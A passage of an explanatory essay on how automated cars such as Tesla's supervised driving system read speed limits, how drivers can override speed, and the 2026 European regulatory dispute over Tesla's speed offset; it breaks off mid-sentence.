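# Speed limits and driver override in automated driving

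## How an automated car learns the speed limit and how a driver can change its speed

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in the United States because of faults in their driving software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. One fault was that the software could break traffic law when adjusting the car's speed through zones of changing limits. It made these adjustments in response to the signs it detected or to the margin above the limit that the driver had set.

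Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while a driver watches the road. To obey the speed limit, such a car has to work it out from signs, a digital map, or both, because the limit is a legal rule that no sensor measures directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the equipment in new EU cars that warns of speeding or resists it. The regulation defines the "applicable speed limit" as the highest legal speed on that road for that category of vehicle. It distinguishes this from the "perceived speed limit", or believed limit, which is the value the car's equipment has arrived at. The car can act only on the believed limit, which may be wrong.

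### From the sign to the brakes

A car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road towards a village, where a roadside sign lowers the limit to 50. A camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, and sign recognition software finds the sign in the images, distinguishes it from other kinds of sign and reads the number. Under the ISA rules, the equipment must have the new limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign, which at 80 km/h is 44 metres past it. This deadline applies only if the camera has a clear view of the sign for at least one second, the sign is undamaged and uncovered, and there is no fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun.

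A map can supply the same limit sooner. The car locates itself on a stored map by satellite positioning and looks up the limit for that stretch of road, so it can begin to slow before the camera detects a sign. But the map can be out of date. The ISA rules require manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, and roadworks can start and finish between updates. Manufacturers weigh the two sources differently. Tesla's supervised driving system (FSD) relies mainly on cameras, and a recent map adds accuracy, according to the European edition of the manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

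Software then combines the camera reading and the map data into a single estimate of the limit. The European Commission states in the recitals of its regulation that signs should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle, so if the camera reads 50 and the map still has 80, the car should use 50. Long stretches of road have no signs, and there the car has to keep using the last limit it read or rely on the map. If it has no reliable value, it may display an assumed one with a question mark beside it. To be approved, ISA equipment must have the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road.

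The car sets a target speed based on its estimate of the speed limit. European authorities approve supervised driving systems under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which gives every such system a "current maximum speed" that comes either from the limit or from the driver. If the driver had chosen 70 on the country road, the maximum must drop to 50 automatically at the village sign. A driver who had chosen 40 keeps 40, because that is below both the old limit and the new one. When the car leaves the village with its maximum at 50 and the limit returns to 80, the regulation lets the manufacturer decide what the car does. The manufacturer documents that choice for the approving authority.

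The last step is carried out by the driving policy, the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. In the village, it has to slow the car by 30 km/h. This takes 50 metres at 3 m/s², the hardest braking that the ISA rules allow speed-control equipment to use, and 150 metres at 1 m/s². With the 44 metres travelled during recognition added, a car that is working correctly reaches 50 km/h between 95 and 195 metres past the sign. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the scoring rules of the European programme that rates new cars for safety, allows even more time. The car should adopt the new speed, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of the change, and it must begin to slow or give a warning no later than 30 seconds after that.

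When a car is still doing 80 in a built-up area with a limit of 50, the limit shown on the dashboard helps the driver work out what went wrong. If it shows 80, the camera may have missed the sign, or the car may have given more weight to an old map. If it shows 50, the car had the right limit, but its target speed may not have changed, or the driving policy may have braked too little.

### Why the number on a sign is not always the limit

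Some speed limits are implicit, meaning that the sign shows no number. In much of Europe, a town's name board brings the national limit for built-up areas into effect. Signs at motorway entrances and residential zones work in the same way. The ISA rules also count a number with a stroke through it as implicit, because it ends one limit without stating the next. To work out the limit from such a sign, the car has to know which country it is in and what type of road it is on. The rules let manufacturers leave the choice of country to the driver.

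Temporary limits at roadworks often appear only on the crew's signs. One of the Commission's ISA tests covers these limits, and a car can pass it by reading the signs or by using live information from other vehicles. Variable limits appear on electronic signs, commonly above a motorway, and can differ between lanes and change from hour to hour. A car can't rely on a value stored last month for these limits, which is one reason Euro NCAP gives more points to cars that stream limit data continuously than to those that download it every quarter.

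A plate or symbol can make a speed limit conditional, restricting it to rain, snow, certain hours or seasons, a stretch that begins some distance ahead, the lane under an arrow, or one class of vehicle. A 60 sign for lorries sets no limit for a car, and Euro NCAP counts ignoring it as the right response. A sign that doesn't apply to a car on its own may apply when the car is towing a caravan. Lorries also carry small discs on the back showing their own top speed. *Industria auto mai are de muncă*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives these discs as an example of what a camera could mistake for the speed limit.

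The law requires much less than Euro NCAP rewards. ISA equipment does not have to account for a trailer, the weather, the time of day or the driver's age and experience. It may assume the most common conditions, so a car towing a caravan can show the wrong limit and still fully comply. According to the recitals in the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission did not want to require the equipment to interpret signs better than an average human driver can.

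### An explicit number or one influence among many

The description so far assumes a modular design, in which the believed limit is a number that one program passes to the next. Sign recognition sends "50" to a planner, and a written rule converts it into a speed ceiling. For instance, the rule might add the driver's chosen margin to the believed limit, so a margin of 10 per cent gives 50 × 1.10 = 55 km/h. If the car then drives at 70 km/h, an engineer can look up what the planner received and find the faulty step.

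An end-to-end system is a single trained network that turns camera images into driving commands, without separately written planning rules. Tesla moved towards this design with version 12 of FSD. In *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting*, Armstrong reported that a network trained on millions of video clips was said to replace more than 300,000 lines of code, and that FSD would now determine an appropriate speed instead of following the limit and the driver's margin. In such a network, a speed limit sign affects the car's speed only to the extent that the network has been trained to respond to it. The US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists the posted limit, navigation data, past data from other Teslas and the speed of surrounding vehicles as factors that help determine the car's speed.

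The European version keeps a maximum speed, which caps the car without setting how fast it drives below the cap. In the form that the Dutch authorities first approved, a function called contextual speed could adjust this cap to the traffic. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes it as a setting under which the car adapts to other traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. The agency adds that the Dutch approval includes several exemptions because current law does not fully fit a system that works as a single entity.

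UN Regulation 171 illustrates the poor fit. It requires the car to continuously display the speed limit it has determined. An end-to-end system can meet that requirement by producing a figure for the screen, but that figure does not have to control the car's speed. Comparing the dashboard with the car's speed, as in the village example, therefore reveals less. The comparison still shows that the car read the sign, but it no longer points to a separate step that failed to pass the limit on.

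### What the driver can change

Drivers have six ordinary ways of influencing the speed, though few cars offer all of them.

| Input | What it normally does |
|---|---|
| Set speed | Puts a ceiling in km/h or mph on the car's speed |
| Speed offset | Lets the car exceed the believed limit by a chosen margin, which moves with each change of limit |
| Speed profile | Selects a named driving style, from which the system derives its own speed |
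| Accelerator | Raises the speed at once while the system stays on; afterwards the system returns to its current maximum |
| Brake | Slows the car and ends speed control until the driver restarts it |
| Switching off | Hands steering and speed back to the driver |

UN Regulation 171 requires a means of choosing a set speed and forbids a default offset above the limit. Tesla's European system nevertheless has an offset, under a provisional approval that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted in April 2026. At first the offset could reach 50 per cent, which allowed 150 km/h where the limit was 100, or 45 km/h where it was 30. In autumn 2026 RDW approved an update that lowers the maximum to 10 per cent and resets the offset to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. The update also changed the system's name to Tesla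 Assisted Driving, which RDW had approved. Euro NCAP accepts an offset of up to 10 km/h in either direction. Traficom points out that an offset on a learned system raises the speed the car may reach but, unlike cruise control, does not make the car hold that speed.

In the United States, Tesla has replaced the number with five speed profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla currently says Sloth drives "at or below the speed limit". Its descriptions of the other four don't mention the limit; Standard, for example, adjusts its speed to match the flow of traffic. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported that Chill and Standard can exceed the posted limit, and that Sloth had become the default for new cars and first-time users. Tesla's manual for some older Model S cars still includes a percentage offset, described as a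 margin for keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the limit.

Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the system's choice of speed while the system stays on, although Tesla warns that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles. Pressing the brake turns the whole system off, including the steering. A driver who wants to go slightly slower and keep the automated steering has to use the scroll button on the steering wheel. In Europe this button lowers the maximum speed, but in the US it selects a calmer driving profile, and the driver finds out the resulting speed only afterwards.

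### Who is responsible for the speed

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving systems into numbered levels by how much of the driving they do. A Level 1 system (driver assistance) controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system (partial automation) controls both, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Dutch and Finnish authorities also call Level 2 systems "driver assistance", as is usual in the debate over speed. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving, which means the system can handle every situation its makers could reasonably expect within the conditions it was designed for. The driver may turn to something else only at these levels.

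Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. RDW states that a car equipped with it is not self-driving, and under Tesla's European manual the driver is always responsible for the speed, even when the system is engaged. If the car mistakes a 50 km/h zone for an 80 km/h zone and drives too fast, the driver is responsible for speeding.

The wording of UN Regulation 171 reflects this division of labour. A system "shall aim to" determine the speed limit for its lane, a phrase the drafters reserved for tasks that a system cannot always achieve, but it "shall" keep the car within the current maximum speed. The driver therefore has to correct the speed when the system gets the limit wrong. At the higher levels of automation, no driver is there to do so. The ISA rules make a small allowance for this. Where an automated system both watches the road and controls the speed, the car may switch off its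 speed warnings without telling the driver.

### Who should have the last word

Although the driver is responsible for the car's speed, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, opposes letting drivers set it above the legal limit. Its representative told a UN working party that nothing justified doing so, though he accepted letting drivers override the limit with the accelerator as a good compromise, according to the record on GlobalAutoRegs. ETSC has since asked the EU to reject both Tesla's offset and its use of surrounding traffic to set the maximum speed, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*.

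Others would let the driver decide, who can often see that the car has the limit wrong and who is liable if it speeds. Electrek (2026) published a complaint from an owner who didn't mind FSD exceeding the limit, within reason, but wanted Tesla to restore the setting for how far over it could go, which was removed in version 14. With Tesla's US speed profiles, the driver instead picks only a style, and the learned system chooses the speed based on the road and the traffic.

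Which of these is right depends largely on five questions of fact. How do cameras misread signs, and how often? Each misreading weakens the case for a car that always enforces the limit it detects. How do maps go wrong, and do they correct the camera's mistakes or add their own? Do learned driving policies follow the limits they detect and the settings their drivers choose? If they don't, neither a legal cap nor a driver's preference will reliably control the car's speed. Is a car safer when it keeps to the limit or when it keeps pace with traffic that exceeds it? And does letting drivers override the car protect anyone, given that a driver who can use the pedal to correct a false 30 limit on a motorway can also use it to drive at 80 through a village?

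## The view that an automated car should never exceed the limit

On 30 April 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration, which builds and maintains Sweden's state roads, wrote to the EU committee that decides whether drivers across the bloc may use Tesla's supervised driving system. It asked the committee to vote no unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June.

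The agency objected to the speed offset. It argued that allowing automated systems to exceed limits "systematically" risks "undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation", as reported in Electrek's *Sweden tells EU to reject Tesla ‘FSD’ unless speeding is removed*. ETSC takes the same view and has developed the legal argument in more detail.

### One driver's offence and a setting in every car

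The Swedish objection is based on the difference between a driver speeding and a manufacturer selling a system that can speed for the driver. A driver who does 60 where the limit is 50 commits one offence on one road. He has to keep pressing the accelerator to continue, the police can fine him, and other drivers decide for themselves whether to speed. With a speed offset, the manufacturer writes the option into the software once, and every car that runs the software has it. Once a driver has chosen a margin, the car can exceed the limit on one road after another without any further action from him. By 1 September 2026, more than 70,000 people were using the system in the first five countries to allow it, according to Tesla figures that ETSC cites and SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) repeats.

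The approval itself damages the law. European authorities must approve a driving system before anyone can sell it, so when they approve one with a menu for exceeding the limit, they certify a feature that helps drivers do something another part of the state fines. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) reports ETSC's warning that EU approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring speed limits in future vehicles.

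The final argument for this view is that an offset deliberately gives up a safety gain that automation was meant to bring. People speed because they are late or didn't notice the sign. Software is under no time pressure, and a car that has the right limit could keep to it on every trip, whoever is in the driver's seat. This is also why the Swedish agency could ask for such a small change, since Tesla only had to remove a setting.

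Tesla answers that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs, a news site on electric cars. Several governments accept this. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority said drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the limit. But holding the driver responsible only determines who pays the fine and doesn't slow the car. The Swedish complaint was about the speed and the state's approval of it.

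A better reply is that the argument overstates what Tesla built. An offset does nothing until a driver selects it, so only some of the cars that offer the option will speed. Contextual speed is closer to a built-in breach, because the system itself exceeds the limit. ETSC opposes that function too, arguing that it lets a car use other drivers' offences to justify its own. According to Auto.cz, ETSC does not object to a car using road layout or markings to work out the limit.

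ETSC also accepts an exception when the driver overrides the limit with the accelerator. This fits the argument because pressing the pedal is an individual act that stops when the driver's foot lifts. The view still rules out a car that chooses or holds a speed above the limit without the driver's foot on the pedal. In practice, such a rule can apply only to the car's estimate of the limit.

### What UN Regulation 171 forbids

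ETSC says the offset is illegal as well as undesirable, citing paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of UN Regulation 171, which bans default offsets above the limit. Tesla's approval includes exemptions from parts of that regulation, but ETSC says they never covered the offset.

Tesla's published summary of the exemptions it requested, *Article 39*, supports ETSC on this point. It lists five requests. Two would let the system start manoeuvres by itself and stop prompting the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads. One would let it start a manoeuvre even after it has warned the driver for inattention, and another would allow sharper cornering than the regulation permits. The fifth would let the system adjust its maximum speed in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". The system makes that adjustment itself, and none of the five requests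 mentions a margin that the driver sets.

The omission matters because a manufacturer seeking such an exemption must state which rules its technology is incompatible with and present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. If the offset was not in the application, Tesla never had to show this for the offset. A system that responds to traffic is different from a driver who picks a percentage on an empty road, which weakens any argument that the fifth request covers the offset. Defenders of the approval could still make that argument, since RDW described the margin as serving safety and traffic flow, according to UA.News. Outsiders cannot settle this from the file because RDW has not published its criteria or test results. It says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it during approval.

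### The dispute from April to December 2026

RDW approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's vehicle approval law. Article 39 covers new technology that doesn't fit the current rules. Ford had already used it for BlueCruise, a hands-free system that works only on certain motorways. RDW said at the time that its approval of Tesla's system applied only in the Netherlands until the member states had voted, though other countries could recognise it on their own roads in the meantime.

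ETSC wrote to RDW six days after the approval with nine questions, which appear in ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). They covered the evidence for safety, driver monitoring and the American investigations into Tesla, but none mentioned the speed offset. The Swedish letter followed two weeks later.

By the time Reuters reported that letter in June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had recognised the Dutch approval. Finland and Norway had raised concerns alongside Sweden, although Norway is outside the EU and has no vote. Sweden's position was less settled than the letter suggests, because the Transport Administration can only make recommendations. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents the country on the committee, and it said in June that it was still working out Sweden's position. By then it had raised its concerns with Tesla and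 RDW, including at a two-hour meeting on 4 June. A spokesperson for the Administration expected Sweden's representative to vote yes only if Tesla removed the speeding function.

RDW defended its work the same month in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs and required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", or about 600 kilometres per car. RDW did not define "relevant". Even a much longer record without crashes could resolve at most half of the Swedish objection, because the Administration also objected to the approval's effect on the law.

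The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles met in June and again in October without voting. A week before the October meeting, ETSC published its legal argument in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). ETSC wanted both speed functions rejected and no vote on the system until after a public debate on hands-free driving outside motorways. Its objections therefore go beyond the Swedish one, and removing the offset would not resolve them all.

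German authorities prompted the change. They would support EU approval only if Tesla reduced the speed margin and stopped using the name "Full Self-Driving", which they considered misleading, according to the Romanian report *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa*. Tesla asked RDW to approve the changes, and RDW announced on 3 November that it had done so, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The update cut the largest offset from 50 per cent to 10 and added the reset at each start. RDW called the changes minor and said that other speed functions were now off by default, but it did not name them, so it is unclear whether they include contextual speed.

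Italy recognised the approval on 19 November. It was the twelfth state to allow the system, after the Netherlands, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Finland allowed it despite its earlier concerns, and its transport agency, Traficom, still describes contextual speed as a departure from current legislation.

France was the last to change its position. At the end of November, the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie reported that France had concerns about speeding and driver attention and would not authorise the system as it stood. On 4 December, Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote for approval.

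### The vote planned for 15 December

The draft agenda for the committee's meeting on 15 December 2026 lists the Dutch request "with possible vote". No earlier agenda had mentioned a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states (55 per cent), with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population between them.

The population rule is the harder one for Tesla. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that the twelve states that already allow the system have close to 30 per cent of the EU's people. Germany and France together have about a third. If all fourteen voted yes, they would still be one state short and slightly under 65 per cent of the population. Tesla also can't count on all twelve, since a state that recognises the Dutch approval is not committed to voting for it. Traficom has said so publicly, and Estonia had not decided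 in June.

ETSC seems to expect the committee to approve the request. In its *Q&A* (2026) on the approval, published on 1 December, ETSC says it knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected, and that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

After a rejection, the Dutch regulator RDW would have to revoke its approval within six months under Article 39. The Danish road authority told Reuters that the national approvals based on it would also end. Drivers in all twelve countries would lose the system, including in countries whose governments had voted for it.

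ETSC points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that a yes vote would also oblige the Commission, under Article 40 of the same law, to propose changing UN Regulation 171 for all companies to match what the committee had authorised. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that this turns a technical vote behind closed doors into a major policy decision on which it has no formal chance to comment. For anyone who holds that a car should never exceed the limit, the wider rule change is the larger danger, because contextual speed is among the exemptions that Tesla requested.

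### Whether a 10 per cent margin concedes the principle

The November changes removed most of the extra speed that the offset allowed. The highest setting now gives 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 110 km/h where the limit is 100. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at the maximum setting now carries 21 per cent more energy than one at the limit, down from 125 per cent more before the changes. Someone who opposed the offset only because it makes crashes more severe could reasonably accept the new maximum.

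The Swedish and ETSC objections were partly legal. The ban in UN Regulation 171 allows no offset, however small, so a 10 per cent offset breaks it just as a 50 per cent offset does. ETSC makes this point in its Q&A, with the example of a car that may do 132 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120. The Swedish letter asked Tesla to remove the function, and Tesla has kept it. The smaller offset may even do more to normalise speeding by automated cars. Few people would defend 150 on a road with a limit of 100, but 110 is easy to accept. By this view's own standard, an authority that approves the 10 per cent margin gives up the principle, because it officially sets how far an automated car may exceed the limit.

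The reset to zero is a more interesting concession than the percentage. Before November, a driver could choose a margin once and keep it for every later journey, which made the offset very unlike an ordinary driver's offence. Now the driver has to choose again on each trip, so the speeding is closer to an individual act. The reset also gives Tesla a possible argument about the wording of the ban, since a setting that disappears when the car stops is arguably not a "default". ETSC rejects that reading because the driver can still set the margin for a whole trip. I think the text suggests that ETSC is right only if "default" means a standing instruction within a journey. The regulation's drafters could settle the point by defining the word.

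Cars would still speed a good deal if the offset were removed. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system in 30 km/h zones around Brussels without using the offset or contextual speed. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches and averaged 44 km/h, almost the 45 km/h that the old offset would have allowed. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reported that the screen often gave the limit as 50, even where it also showed that the system had recognised a 30 sign. If the system is using a limit of 50, a car doing 44 already complies with a rule against exceeding that limit.

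## The view that the driver should decide the speed

The argument for letting the driver decide the speed is that whoever answers for the car's speed must be able to control it, and that the driver can often see what the car has missed. Johanna.be, for example, found Tesla's system using a limit of 50 km/h on streets where the limit was 30. The person in the driver's seat could read the sign and would have to pay the fine.

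If the law holds drivers responsible for speeding while an assistance system is in use, it has to leave them a way to choose their speed, because the threat of a fine can only deter a driver who is able to slow the car. In Parker, Colorado, police stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph on a 45 mph road, and the driver protested that Autopilot had been in control. The police replied that drivers remain legally responsible whatever assistance system they use, according to TechRadar's *»Det var ikke mig, der kørte«*. In its explanation of the Dutch approval, RDW writes that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control".

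In September 2023, while a UN working party was drafting what became UN Regulation 171, the carmakers' international association, OICA, argued on practical grounds that the driver should decide the speed, because in some situations only the driver could. GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2023) lists OICA's examples: a misread limit, poor road infrastructure, an ambiguous situation, the flow of traffic, and an inaccurate speedometer. Carmakers have an interest in this position, since a driver who chooses the speed also takes the blame for it. Still, most of the examples are hard to dispute, and the EU accepts much of the list in its own rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA).

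### Why Denmark and Estonia accepted the offset

Denmark had been one of the countries with doubts and had raised concerns at EU level, including about how the system handles speed limits, according to Dagens PS's *Danmark godkänner Teslas omtalade teknik*. On 9 June 2026 the Danish road authority announced that it had accepted the Dutch approval after reviewing the technical documents itself.

Ten days later, with the Swedish letter now public, the authority explained itself in writing. Team leader Tanja Skyum-Nielsen said it knew that drivers could set the system to exceed the limit, but that the system only assists, so the driver is fully responsible for the driving, including the speed. She said a driver can always adjust the speed easily, as with cruise control, and that the authority expected the system to improve safety, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis*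 (2026). In an earlier statement that appears in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark godkjenner Tesla-selvkjøring*, she said the driver is also responsible for crashes.

Estonian officials reasoned in much the same way. Jürgo Vahtra, head of vehicle technology at the Estonian Transport Administration, said the driver is responsible for "the vehicle's entire driving behaviour and safety". Estonia therefore did not need to change its laws, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads*. The administration called the approval a logical next step for a country that has allowed self-driving and remotely operated vehicles since 2017. One Estonian Tesla owner hoped the cars would drive a little more slowly and set an example for other drivers.

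A motorist might argue that drivers should control the speed because they are responsible for it. Both authorities instead use the driver's responsibility to argue that they can approve a system that exceeds the limit. Their argument is much weaker, because it would justify an offset of any size. In June it was used to justify one of 50 per cent. It is also hard to reconcile with UN Regulation 171, which makes the driver responsible but still requires manufacturers to take effective measures against "reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver".

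Torben Lund Kudsk, political director of the Danish motorists' association FDM, agreed that the driver is legally responsible but told the Ritzau news agency that letting the car go too fast "sends the wrong signal", B.T. reports.

Skyum-Nielsen's comparison with cruise control is the better argument. Drivers have long been able to set cruise control to 100 on a road with a limit of 80, and few people want to ban it. It would be odd to deny the same choice to a driver whose car also steers. But this justifies letting the driver set a speed, not necessarily an offset. Cruise control set to 100 stays at 100 until the driver changes it, whereas an offset applies the driver's margin to every new limit.

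### What the offset was meant to solve

In June 2026, when the maximum offset was still 50 per cent, the Finnish agency Traficom gave the fullest official account of why the offset exists. It said that the system sometimes gets the limit wrong, and that without some flexibility the car could travel too slowly for the situation. According to Traficom, Tesla also justified the offset by saying that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers don't.

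Correcting a misread sign can take a much larger offset than keeping up with traffic. Suppose the car reads 60 km/h on a Finnish highway where the limit is 80. The driver needs an offset of 33 per cent to reach the legal speed. If the car reads 80 where the limit is 100, the driver needs 25 per cent. The original offset was large enough for both errors, but the 10 per cent that RDW approved in November allows only 66 and 88 km/h. The smaller offset can still help a car keep up with traffic slightly above the limit, but it is of little use for correcting misread signs.

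A percentage margin over the detected limit was never a good remedy for a false reading. If a driver chose 33 per cent to correct a limit wrongly read as 60, the margin would still apply in the next village, where it would allow 67 under a correctly read limit of 50. The driver only needs to correct the limit on one stretch of road, and can do that by setting a speed or using the accelerator, without affecting the next limit.

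Traficom also warned that the margin "enables intentional speeding". Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, said speeding is very common in Finland and may become so with this system too. The agency examined whether the Dutch assessment had adequately considered drivers whose choices lead to exceptionally high speeds for the conditions. It also noted that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it wasn't trained for.

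The one firm ceiling was that the offset could not take a car on a Finnish motorway above 120 km/h, the country's highest speed limit. UN Regulation 171 requires such a national cap. If Traficom is right, ETSC's example of a car doing 132 km/h on a motorway with a 120 km/h limit could not occur in Finland.

Traficom did not reject the comparison with ordinary cars, which drivers can take above the limit with or without cruise control, but it did not consider the comparison decisive. When RDW announced the smaller offset on 3 November, UA.News listed nine countries as recognising the Dutch approval. Finland was not among them, but it had joined them by 19 November.

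### How European rules give the driver the last word

EU law already lets drivers overrule the speed-limit system in every new car. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), a general law on vehicle safety, made intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory. ISA must be able to alert drivers who exceed the limit, through the accelerator pedal or another dedicated signal, but they must still be able to go faster than the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch it off, although it comes back on each time they start the car.

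Under the Commission's detailed rules, manufacturers can choose from four kinds of feedback. Two begin with a visual warning and add either a sound or a vibration if the driver stays above the limit. In the third, the accelerator pedal pushes back against the driver's foot. The fourth is a speed control function, which automatically slows the car until the driver presses the pedal harder. The Commission did not know which kind worked best on real roads when it wrote the rules, so it required an assessment by the end of 2025.

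The European Commission leaves the final decision to the driver because the speed limit the system detects may be wrong. Its recitals list missing, vandalised and manipulated signs, signs in the wrong place, bad weather, and complicated or implicit restrictions. The Commission therefore concludes that the driver is always responsible for obeying traffic rules and that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can only work on a best-effort basis. The possibility of error explains why a driver must be able to override a false limit, such as 30 on a motorway, but it is not a reason to exceed a correct one.

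In 2023, the UN working party considered two options for cars that also steer. The record gives only their numbers. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom preferred option 1, Norway backed option 2, and ETSC wanted systems to enforce the limits they detect. The working party chose option 1 and noted the other two positions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UNECE regulation that followed the dispute over Tesla's offset requires that drivers be able to choose a maximum speed anywhere within the range for which the manufacturer designed the system. It prohibits only the default offset, and does not require the driver's chosen maximum to stay below the limit the system has determined. A driver in a 50 zone can therefore set 70, and the car may hold it, provided that 70 does not exceed the highest limit in the country and national law does not forbid it. The car must then show at least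 a visual signal that it is over the limit.

The regulation also allows a feature that asks the driver to confirm or reject a new maximum speed before the car adopts it. This would let a driver reject a limit of 30 that the car had detected wrongly on a motorway, but also a correct limit of 50 at the edge of a village. Another paragraph requires the maximum to drop automatically when the limit falls below it, and the regulation does not explain how the two rules apply together. Parts of the 2024 wording may change, because a UN group proposed amendments in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

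A passage in the introduction about lane changes and turns comes closest to stating the driver's case as a legal principle. When the system starts a manoeuvre itself, its makers must have designed it to follow national traffic rules, but when the driver starts one, the system merely assists "without ensuring compliance with national traffic rules". The passage doesn't cover speed, but it assigns responsibility as this view would, with the driver answering for the legality of what the driver orders.

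### Drivers who lost the set speed

In October 2025, version 14 of FSD gave drivers in North America less control over speed by replacing the adjustable speed setting with named profiles. The complaints that followed are anecdotal. They come from columnists and forum users, and people who are content with a change seldom write about it.

Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, received a speeding ticket in Quebec less than two minutes after switching FSD on. The car was doing 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. He had selected Standard, the middle of the five profiles, though he concedes that his video doesn't show this. He would have set the old control to allow 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have stopped accelerating at about 65 km/h. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, he accepts responsibility for the fine but wants control over the speed, asking Tesla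 to "give me back the tool to set it". He now uses FSD less on ordinary roads.

Larry Magid, an American technology columnist, thought drivers should always have a way to lower the car's speed. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, he writes that an update had taken away "the ability to set a maximum speed". He tested version 14.1.4 of FSD outside a school after checking that there were no children nearby. In Standard mode, the car passed at 30 mph while its screen showed a limit of 20. He found that only Sloth mode stayed within the limit.

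Owners on a Cybertruck forum had similar complaints. A driver from Utah, posting as browncowboy, wanted to go slower in snow, in freezing rain and on winding canyon roads. He had found a separate setting that still capped the car's speed, but it went no lower than 50 mph and he could change it only when parked. Another owner, in Florida, lived in a community with a 25 mph limit, but his car treated the limit as 30 or 45. He had used version 13 there almost all the time and now had to keep switching version 14 off. He hoped to set the cap to 25, which would not work if the minimum is 50. Sloth might not help him either, because a car that keeps to the wrong limit could still do 45.

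Some drivers on the forum did not want to slow down. One in New Jersey complained that after an update he had to keep pressing the accelerator to get the car above the limit, even in Hurry mode. Another owner objected to low caps because a driver may need to speed up quickly to get out of danger. A third blamed Mad Max mode for a ticket and said that a police officer had put his speed at 88 mph or more. Another owner replied that FSD will not go that fast.

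These stories don't show how many drivers miss being able to set a speed, or how often FSD drives faster than they want. But Lambert and Magid independently describe the same problem. Each was liable for a speed he had not chosen and had no setting for the speed he wanted.

### Going slower and going faster

Some of the complaints come from drivers who want to go slower than the system would, and others come from drivers who want to go faster. The European debate also tends to mix these two wishes. The argument from responsibility is much stronger for drivers who want to go slower.

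A speed limit is a maximum, and drivers have a duty to go below it when conditions require, such as when there is ice on the road or children are outside a school. In its manual, Tesla tells drivers to "drive at a safe speed based on traffic and road conditions", as quoted by TimesLIVE. A driver who can slow down only by switching the system off has no proper way to carry out that duty. Slowing down can annoy the drivers behind, and may put them at risk if the car is far slower than the traffic, but it doesn't break the limit and usually makes a crash less severe.

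Whether the driver's responsibility justifies going faster depends on whether the car has the correct limit. If the car is using a limit of 60 where the limit is 80, a driver who wants to go 80 is asking only to drive legally. If the car has correctly read the limit as 80 and the driver wants to go 100, the driver's liability does not justify the higher speed. Having to pay a fine for an offence does not give anyone a right to commit it, and the fine does not undo the injuries of a cyclist whom the car hits. The higher speed needs another justification, such as the claim that keeping up with traffic is safer.

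The car cannot tell these two drivers apart, because both ask for 20 km/h more than the limit it believes in. A rule-maker can still control how long the request lasts. UN Regulation 171 does this by treating a choice to go slower quite differently from a choice to go faster:

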